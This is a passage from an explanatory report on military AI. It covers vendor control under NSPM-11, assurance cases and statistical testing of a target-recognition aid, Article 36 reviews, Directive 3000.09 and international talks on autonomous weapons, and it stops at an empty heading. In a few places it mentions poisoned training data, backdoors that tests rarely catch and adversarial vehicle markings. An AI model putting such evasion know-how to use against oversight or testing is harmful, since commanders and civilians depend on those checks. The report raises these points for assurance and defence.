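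The main difficulty for the headquarters is that OpenAI's safeguards depend on OpenAI's staff and a cloud the company can reach, while the headquarters has to work for days without its long-distance lines. The headquarters could ask a developer to install the same classifiers in its server room, but headquarters staff would then run them.

### NSPM-11 and its clause on vendors

In June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. It requires agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors, and it orders a revision of the policy on autonomous weapons. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, agencies must also ensure that no company or other entity can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that US forces depend on.

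Inside a strict air gap, the clause changes little, since a developer in Anthropic's position could do none of these things anyway. One exception is a product that stops working when its licence expires, which staff should check for before they install it. The clause matters more in a cloud. In February, OpenAI claimed "full discretion" over its safety software, but making a classifier stricter might count as modifying the system, in which case OpenAI would need the government's approval.

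Supporters of the clause argue that elected leaders and the officers under them should control military operations because they, unlike a company, answer to the public. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made this argument after the April ruling. A commander also has to know that a tool will work. Michael told the California court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to their limits. A unit under fire cannot wait for that permission. Security is also a concern, because an enemy who breaks into a vendor may be able to switch off any system that the vendor can switch off remotely.

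Anthropic's defenders reply that a contractual limit does not give the company a veto over operations. The Pentagon knew the limits when it bought Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any vendor. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that the problem begins when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on. His argument is more persuasive against a vendor that can act remotely than against one that can only end the contract.

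One objection to the clause is that if the developer can neither see nor stop how the force uses the model, everyone who knows about that use works for the government or under contract to it. The only limit is then that the use be lawful, and government lawyers may decide in secret what that means. Supporters can answer that inspectors, courts and Congress are the proper check on the armed forces, and that a developer sees only fragments of an operation. But those bodies can act only on what they learn, and unless inspectors can read the local logs, they may know as little as the developer does.

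The clause could also delay a necessary withdrawal. A developer may discover that a version gives dangerously wrong answers, or that someone poisoned its training data. If it has to wait for approval before withdrawing that version from a cloud, units will go on using it. Supporters would reply that a sudden withdrawal can also be dangerous, since only the force knows who is relying on the system at that moment. Officials can address both concerns by agreeing on an emergency procedure in advance. At the headquarters, a signed warning from the developer could allow the duty officer to stop the affected function at once, and the authorising official would decide within a day whether to restore it.

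### What a usage policy is worth

A developer that cannot observe how its system is used usually learns of a breach only if someone tells it. The people who know may be unable to do so because the evidence is secret. Asking questions may also put a vendor's contract at risk. When an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation, the Pentagon later cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports Anthropic's argument that the September ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

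If the developer does learn of a breach, it can sue, end the contract or refuse to supply the next model. Refusal hurts the force more as its old copy falls further behind newer models. But the old copy keeps working, and a large force can switch to another vendor. A usage policy alone is therefore weak protection against a force determined to break it.

A usage policy has more effect on people who want to follow the rules. An analyst can cite it when refusing an improper request, and a reviewer can search the logs for the uses it prohibits. A force can also turn some of the policy's terms into technical limits. If the headquarters does not connect the language model to any weapon or give it bulk records about the country's own citizens, those limits hold whether or not the developer can see them. An administrator could remove them later, so the reviewer should check the model's connections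 and data sources every month and report any change to the authorising official.

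## Testing and approving the system before use

Monitoring reveals faults only after the image-recognition system enters service. Before then, somebody has to decide whether officers may rely on it when they choose targets. An assurance case sets out the grounds for that decision so that someone else can check them.

### An assurance case for the image-recognition system

An assurance case consists of a claim about the system, an argument for the claim, the evidence behind the argument, and the conditions under which the claim holds. Engineers have long written similar documents for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) applies the method to AI, with evidence ranging from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity test reports. It also requires a plan for keeping the case valid throughout the system's life.

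The headquarters could test the claim that officers may use the system to find rocket launchers in daylight images taken in summer by its two types of drone over its present area of operations. "The system is accurate" is too vague to test. The results below are invented.

| Part of the claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85 per cent of its recommendations are right | Analysts checked recommendations from days chosen at random | 900 of 1,000 were right |
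| It finds at least 90 per cent of the launchers in view | Analysts knew from other sources where some launchers stood | It found 190 of 200 |
| It marks fewer than 1 ambulance in 1,000 as a launcher | Testers showed it many different ambulances | It marked none of 3,000 |
| Officers make fewer mistakes with it than without it | Officers reviewed similar images both ways | Results of the officers' trial |
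| The version in use is the one that staff tested | Any change to the weights changes the hash | The hashes match |

This evidence does not support the claim for images taken at night, in snow or with a new camera, so officers should go back to searching those images themselves.

The argument is often weaker than the evidence. In the second row, the launchers analysts already knew about were probably the badly hidden ones, so the system may find far fewer than 95 per cent of the rest. Whoever writes a case can easily overlook a gap like this, so someone else should look for flaws in it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people working on it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

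### Tests by the developer and inside the enclave

The developer tests the model first. It can run millions of images through the model cheaply, and it knows what data the model was trained on. But it has few or none of the headquarters' secret images, and its test results tend to overstate how well the model performs, because engineers keep adjusting a model until it does well on the images they have.

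The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, divides the image data into four sets. The developer trains the model on one set, adjusts its settings with another, and shares a third with the testers so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers also keep an independent set, which shares no images with the others and which the developer never sees. The manual also instructs programme managers to secure access to the training data and the model's technical details. A buyer needs to write this access into the contract because a commercial developer may otherwise refuse it.

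Inside the enclave, staff run the independent test set on the same hardware and the same compressed copy of the weights that officers will use. Two analysts label each image without seeing the system's output, and a third settles disagreements. The set should include blurred pictures, launchers under nets, and farm vehicles with a similar outline to launchers. It should also include images from outside the approved conditions, because the system has to handle those safely too, for instance by flagging them as unfamiliar.

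The American manual also requires tests against deliberate deception, such as patterns an enemy paints on a vehicle to fool the software. Such tests will rarely find a backdoor planted in training.

### How many faultless trials are enough

The system marked none of the 3,000 ambulances. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would therefore have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000.

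After n independent trials with no failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

Under this rule, a short test proves little. A language model that answers all 200 of its nightly test questions correctly could still be wrong 1.5 per cent of the time, even if those questions were a random sample of the analysts' real ones. At 8,000 questions a day, that would be 120 wrong answers.

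A good system can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 3,000, three times better than the claim, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Testers can plan for this by allowing for failures in advance, but then they need more trials. Supporting the limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials if one failure is allowed and about 6,300 if two are.

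Staff have to repeat the testing for each new version of the model, since new weights may fail on images that the old ones handled. Retesting is much faster if they have kept the labelled images. Labelling 3,000 images at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, but running them through a new version may take less than one. Staff can reuse the images only while they remain independent of the model's development. If staff try six versions and keep the one with the best score, part of that score is luck, and they need fresh images to test it.

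### Why most of a good detector's alarms can be false

Suppose 1 object in 100 is a target, and a detector correctly marks 95 per cent of targets and ignores 95 per cent of everything else. Among 10,000 objects, it marks 95 of the 100 targets, but also 5 per cent of the 9,900 other objects, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 alarms are right, about 16 per cent.

| Share of objects that are targets | Share of alarms that are right |
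|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | 68 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 16 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 per cent |

A supplier could truthfully advertise this detector as 95 per cent accurate. The American manual distinguishes accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, from recall, the share of real targets that the system finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are right. The detector's recall is also 95 per cent, but its precision is 16 per cent. Accuracy is the least useful of these figures when targets are rare, because a program that never marked anything would be 99 per cent accurate here.

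The table also shows how a system can do well in tests and badly in the field. Developers often include as many images of targets as of other objects, because a model needs many examples of a rare vehicle to learn to recognise it. Precision measured on those images would be 95 per cent. Testers should measure precision on images with the same proportion of targets as the system will see in use, or recalculate it for that proportion.

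To reach the 85 per cent precision in the assurance case with the same recall, the detector could mistake only about 1 in 590 other objects for a launcher. If the enemy then withdrew nine tenths of its launchers, precision would drop to about 36 per cent without any change in the model. The conditions in the assurance case should therefore state how common launchers must be for the 85 per cent to hold.

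### Why trials are seldom independent or like war

Both calculations assume that test images resemble the images the system will meet, and the 3/n rule also assumes that each trial is independent. Suppose the 3,000 ambulance pictures came from 100 flights, with 30 pictures from each. Pictures from one flight share the same light, road and camera angle, so if the system gets one right, it will probably get the others right. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the number of pictures per flight and r is how strongly their results correlate. With r at 0.5, the 3,000 pictures count as about 194 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 65. Adding flights would lower this limit far more than adding pictures from the same flights.

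Even independent trials may not reflect combat conditions. Testers photograph vehicles they can borrow, usually clean ones on a training area, with no smoke and few civilians. There may be no pictures of the enemy's newest launcher. Testers can generate artificial ones, but a model may react to details in them that a person would never notice, so good results on artificial pictures may not apply to real ones.

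An enemy will also adapt to the system. Once it realises that drones are finding its launchers, it will move them into barns or park decoys in the open, and the failure rate from last month's tests will no longer apply. More trials on old images cannot correct for this. Testers can reduce the problem by having a team play the enemy and hide vehicles from the system, though that team will miss some of the real enemy's ideas.

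The correct answer is also sometimes uncertain. A picture may clearly show that a vehicle is a lorry but not whether it carries ammunition or food, so the labels in the test set should record only what the picture shows.

### Trials with officers

The system only recommends, so the decisions officers make with its help are the result that matters. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) argues that tests should include the operators, since forces rely on people to keep such systems' behaviour acceptable. The American manual requires testers to assess whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly.

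At the headquarters, each officer could review one batch of images with the system and a similar batch without it. Half the officers should start with the system and half without it, so that practice does not favour either method. The testers add recommendations they know to be wrong and count how many the officers accept. The testers should also set the pace at one recommendation every 86 seconds for a full shift, because an officer with ten minutes for each image will catch errors that a busy one would miss.

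Officers who know they are being tested will look more carefully than usual, so the trial probably understates how often they let errors through in service. The trial can also show that the system makes officers less accurate. If officers wrongly mark 2 vehicles in 100 without the system and 4 in 100 with it, the headquarters should not use it for this job, however well the system scored on its own.

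### Legal review under Article 36

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. Under Article 36, a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

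A lawyer reviewing a weapon considers whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a force can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. The last question is easy to answer for a rifle, but for a weapon that uses image recognition, the answer depends on how often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones and under what conditions. The lawyer therefore needs the test results and someone who can explain them.

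It is debatable whether the headquarters' system needs an Article 36 review. On a narrow reading, the article excludes the system because it is neither a weapon nor connected to one. On a broader reading, software that determines which vehicles officers consider attacking is part of a means or method of warfare. The broader reading is safer to follow here, because most of the evidence for a review already exists in the assurance case. If engineers later connected the software to a munition, the combination would clearly need a review.

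The article does not define when a modified weapon becomes a new one. Retraining could change what a weapon hits without changing its exterior, so the lawyers should list in the review the changes that would reopen it. States have no duty to publish their reviews, and outsiders can seldom tell how thorough one was. Even after a weapon passes review, a commander still has to judge whether each attack with it is lawful.

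### Approval and retesting after change

The authority to operate covers the risk of running the software on the network. Using its output to choose targets carries a different risk, so the headquarters needs a second decision from someone responsible for the operations. That person should approve one version, identified by its hash, for a limited time and under the conditions in the assurance case. An autonomous weapon would also need the senior review in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

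If the Pentagon's monthly waiver board removes a test, the approval should state which part of the claim now has no evidence. The official will then know what the risk is and may still accept it, for example because troops are under fire and the old method is worse.

After a change, staff need to repeat only the tests whose results it could affect:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Security patch or new driver | A fixed set of images, compared with the stored answers |
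| More strongly compressed weights | The whole enclave test |
| New camera, region or season | The enclave test, with new images |
| New weights | The enclave test and the officers' trial |
| Connection to a weapon | Everything, including the legal review |

A model trained to recognise a new vehicle can lose its ability to recognise an old one, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Tests of new weights must therefore cover the old vehicles as well as the new ones.

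### American, British and NATO guidance

Britain's main document is the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to nearly all military AI, whereas the American manual covers only operational and live-fire testing.

| | US Manual 5000.101 | UK JSP 936, Part 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Covered | Covered, as a named example |
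| Language models | Excluded until test methods mature | Covered, except low-risk office tools |
| Test data | Independent set that developers never see | Separate set for a separate team |
| Users in tests | Required | Required, including after retraining |
| After an update | The programme manager sets criteria for retesting | Staff must test old and new behaviour |
| Numerical pass mark | None | None |

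The headquarters' language model therefore falls outside the American manual. For tests during development, the U.S. Department of Defense has its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a second guidebook, on autonomous systems, which it completed in September 2025 (U.S. Department of Defense, 2025). The department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that methods and tools for this work are still emerging.

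American programme offices have to piece together the guidance they need on AI from many documents. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) applies the planning steps in the Pentagon's software acquisition rules to an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme. The rules covered frequent releases and general cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no direction on training data, tracing each model's origins, when to retrain and what to do about drift. Supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps, but outside the documents that a programme office has to produce. The study examined the texts as they stood in November 2025, not how real programmes use them, and an experienced office may well do more than the rules require.

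JSP 936 is firmer on when to refuse a system. A team must not adopt AI if the uncertainty in the assurance itself poses too much risk. JSP 936 also allows a team to argue that the AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces, but this standard is sensible only if someone has measured how often those people make mistakes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) considers the British framework a stronger foundation than Directive 3000.09, but warns that fixed rules alone cannot keep up with the technology.

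The ministry describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Part 2, which contains the practical guidance, was not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a project with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed Part 1 and found eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and how people and AI interact, according to PulseAugur's summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. The supply of skilled assessors is another constraint, and CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends that Britain develop a market of trusted assurance providers.

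NATO's guidance is more general. Its 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, commits members to principles such as lawfulness, reliability and bias mitigation, and the revision calls for shared testing arrangements. NATO appears to have no public manual that guides testers in as much detail as either national document. An ally that receives a British or American system will therefore have to check for itself what the supplying country's tests covered.

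### The Pentagon's testing office

The American manual came from the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E, which independently checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

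Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025. CBS News gives 118 civilian employees, and Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 positions. By GAO's count, the number fell to 30 in June 2025 and rose to 45 by January 2026.

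The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. But GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked expertise that some programmes needed, for example in electronic warfare. The office also oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, and its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law.

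GAO's evidence shows a higher risk of undetected faults, but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. Supporters of the reorganisation can point out that it streamlined some processes and that people also die when weapons arrive late. Hegseth has said he wants to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". That trade-off makes sense for a weapon whose faults soldiers will notice quickly and can work around, but less sense for target recognition, where users may never learn that a recommendation was wrong.

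The office has moved its annual reports, including old ones, behind a login that requires a Defense Department access card, so outsiders can now see less of its work. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to compile the military's weaknesses from them. That danger is real, but it is a better reason to remove sensitive details than to remove whole reports. Members of Congress complained in a letter of 12 August 2026, released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), that the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

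Even if a system at one headquarters had never been on the office's list, its staff would lose a source of published lessons from other programmes and have fewer specialists to consult. GAO also raised whether the office needs more secure workspace to oversee classified programmes, and whether Congress should explicitly require it to oversee them. Both questions matter for an isolated system on a Secret network.

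### What isolation adds and removes

Some test evidence stays valid for longer on an isolated system, because the version that staff tested stays in use until they replace it. Staff also know which cameras and file formats the system uses, so they can block images from an untested source, although they cannot control what the enemy puts in front of the cameras.

Isolation also means fewer people can find faults. An outside evaluator needs a clearance, permission to enter the site and approval for any test software. University teams that would try to break a public model will not have access to this one. Test results are usually secret, so the headquarters and the developer's other customers cannot easily warn each other of faults.

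Other sites on the same Secret network can help test the system. Two headquarters with the same model could exchange testers and keep their test images hidden from each other's engineers, so that each system is tested on images its own staff did not choose. If the two operate in different terrain, the exchange would also reveal faults that neither could find with its own images. But both sites belong to the same force, and their testers may hesitate to fail a system that its commanders want, so at least one evaluator should report to someone outside the chain of command.

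## What the rules require of people in decisions to use force

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war covers them. Whoever plans or orders an attack must aim it at military targets, refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and take precautions to spare them. The main treaties do not explicitly require a person to approve each engagement, and governments disagree about whether the general duties imply such a requirement.

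National policies set more specific rules. Each policy binds only the country that wrote it, and its government can usually change it on its own. The United States has one of the most detailed policies, which people often misread as requiring a human in the loop.

### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, applies to every part of the Pentagon, including the combatant commands that run operations, but not to the CIA or allied forces. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let the commanders and operators who use them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment."

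The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls the word flexible because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The Congressional Research Service's note on the Anthropic dispute (2026) says the judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person can assess the area and decide to launch, and the weapon can then operate autonomously, so the directive does not require a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 update, told reporters at the time that the directive does not ban any particular weapon either (Breaking Defense, 2023).

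OpenAI's agreement limits autonomous weapons only where law or policy requires human control. If the relevant policy requires only appropriate judgment, that limit may exclude very little.

The directive does limit what people can hand over to a weapon. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator, and a drone that has lost its link can only stop. Operators also need training and a display that clearly shows what the system is doing and how to switch its functions off.

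### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator decides. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, and it counts as operator-supervised if a person can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

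Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

Before development, reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also look for a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need test results under realistic conditions and evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This last requirement could be hard to meet for a weapon that gets its updates across an air gap, because even if engineers fix a fault quickly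 in the laboratory, the unit that found it may wait months for the new model to be approved.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only equipment as targets
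- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The exemption covers only weapons that target equipment. A gun that automatically shoots down rockets over a base can be exempt, but one that automatically fires at people climbing the fence cannot. Exempt weapons still have to meet the requirement on human judgment and pass the ordinary tests and legal review.

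The first exemption depends on intended use, so two identical drones can fall into different categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The category of such a drone may depend on a setting and an order, and combatant commanders must not use a weapon outside its approved category.

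A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The directive does not define how much difference is substantial. New weights that let a weapon recognise one more type of launcher might not require a review, but weights that let it attack lorries probably would.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the requirement for human judgment, which is in a different paragraph. Under a provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Pentagon must inform Congress of any waiver within 30 days, explain why it was issued, identify the weapon and say how long the waiver will last. Some of this information can go into a classified annex.

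The directive excludes several things, including cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones and any system that is not a weapon system. The headquarters' image-recognition system probably falls into the last group because it only makes recommendations. A missile that an officer then fires at a chosen launcher is semi-autonomous. The directive does not set how long the officer must look at the picture before firing.

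It is unclear whether the United States has approved any weapon through the senior review. The directive lets officials approve fully autonomous offensive weapons, so Just Security goes further than the text when it reads the directive as meaning that the US military does not currently authorise them. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed such weapons. Congress should know more than the public, because the Pentagon must report to it every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

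### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. In the update, the Pentagon must ensure that it adopts AI deliberately and that the systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum neither requires nor forbids a human in the loop. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A person on the loop could satisfy that definition.

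The Pentagon appears not to have published the update by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Officials may have signed a revision without announcing it. By law, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, but it need not tell the public. Anyone who has to comply should ask the department's policy office for the version in force.

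Just Security proposes that the update tighten definitions, especially of what counts as a specific target group. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the main problem is software. A program that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike makes the lethal decision, but officials still tend to read the directive as being about drones and munitions. CSIS would count such a program as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

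This would close a gap, since a force could otherwise connect target-selecting software to ordinary missiles and claim that neither part is an autonomous weapon. It would not cover the headquarters' system, because an officer decides on each recommendation. CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Under that broader wording, a program that schedules ammunition deliveries might need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

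In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would turn the requirement on human judgment and the senior review into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not require a person to approve each engagement, and it urges the Pentagon to use these technologies as much as possible. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

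### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

A joint doctrine also sets out the armed forces' official procedures for choosing targets. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg read it and described it in a June report carried by NDTV. The new version is unclassified, but the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018.

The doctrine's new chapter on the future describes current practice as human in the loop, with a person initiating each action. It forecasts a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war and enemies' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and says commanders are responsible for following the law of war, whatever tools they use.

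A Pentagon official replied that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The doctrine and the reply can both be true, because the chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present. But the reply is a statement to a reporter, not a rule, and the official did not define "critical operational decisions". The reply is also hard to reconcile with automatic missile defences, unless the Pentagon does not count those as AI.

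The doctrine does not override the directive. A weapon in which AI initiates the attack and a person monitors it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, so it would need senior approval unless an exemption applied. The chapter shows that military planners expect to want such weapons, but not that anyone has permission to use them.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to supply drones and robots across the armed forces. The military has 11 combatant commands, and the last new one was Space Command in 2019 (The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026)).

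The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for a first working version. A new combatant command needs legislation, though the memo suggests that the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The Senate committee had recommended a similar command in June, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in Congress as doubtful.

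The memo's mission statement covers building and sustaining large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, and creates no new rule about who decides to use force. Directive 3000.09 covers all combatant commands, so it would bind the new one too. But the new headquarters would be under pressure to field drones quickly while keeping their use within the limits senior officials had approved.

### Britain, China and Russia

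Britain's Ministry of Defence does not rule out AI in weapons, but its June 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits in advance. The British wording is about as flexible as the American, and neither requires a human in the loop.

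In June 2026 reports appeared that Britain might loosen its policy. The available account is one line in an article on the Russian news site 72news.ru, *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*. It says the Financial Times had learned that Britain may let AI choose targets in war, but gives no conditions. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because a weapon that chooses targets within limits set by people could already comply with the 2022 paper.

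China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a working paper of 2022 it listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon:

- it is lethal
- no person intervenes or has control at any point in its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills indiscriminately
- it learns on its own and develops in ways that people did not expect

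If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, as the wording suggests, almost any real weapon would be acceptable. Adding an off switch would be enough to exempt it. China can therefore support a ban without giving up any weapon its forces are likely to want.

Russia opposes a binding treaty. It has argued in its papers for the Geneva talks that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. In December 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while 166 states voted for it.

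Russia may already use such a weapon. Just Security reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, can find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making this claim. CSIS contradicts itself on the matter, writing in one place that nobody has fielded full autonomy of this kind and in another that Russia has.

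### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, has called for a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest.

One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The clearest example is a weapon that continues to learn after launch. The ban could cover many other weapons or few, depending on how strictly states read it. Because test conditions seldom match those in war, a strict reader could call most weapons that use image recognition unpredictable. A more lenient reader might accept a weapon that scored well on a test range.

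The other ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. The American directive allows such weapons with senior approval, so the proposed bans and the directive conflict most clearly on this point. The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is not clear-cut, because most tanks have crews.

Restrictions would apply to all other autonomous weapons. States would limit each weapon's types of target, duration and area of operation, and number of attacks. They would also keep these weapons away from places with civilians and require a person to supervise them who could step in. A ship's missile defence could meet these conditions at sea, but a drone that hunts for tanks out of radio contact would have difficulty meeting the requirement for human supervision.

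The proposal is not binding unless states adopt it. The United States has preferred a voluntary text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it issued in November 2023. A year later, 58 states supported it.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They hold a review conference every five years, most recently from 16 to 20 November 2026.

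Before the conference, a group of government experts drew up "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted governments to use these elements to negotiate a binding protocol within one year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed opening negotiations.

They did not succeed. Early on 21 November the conference gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews. The experts may recommend a binding protocol but have no mandate to negotiate one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and argued that a binding treaty is still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

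Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV attributes the obstruction that week mostly to Russia, but notes that both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons. An older list of states that opposed a ban, in the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, includes Russia, the United States, Britain and New Zealand. New Zealand has since joined the group asking for negotiations.

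Most governments want more than the conference agreed. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but General Assembly resolutions do not bind states. Supporters could avoid the convention's consensus rule by writing a separate treaty, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. China, Russia and the United States never joined that treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that ratified it.

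### Three cases

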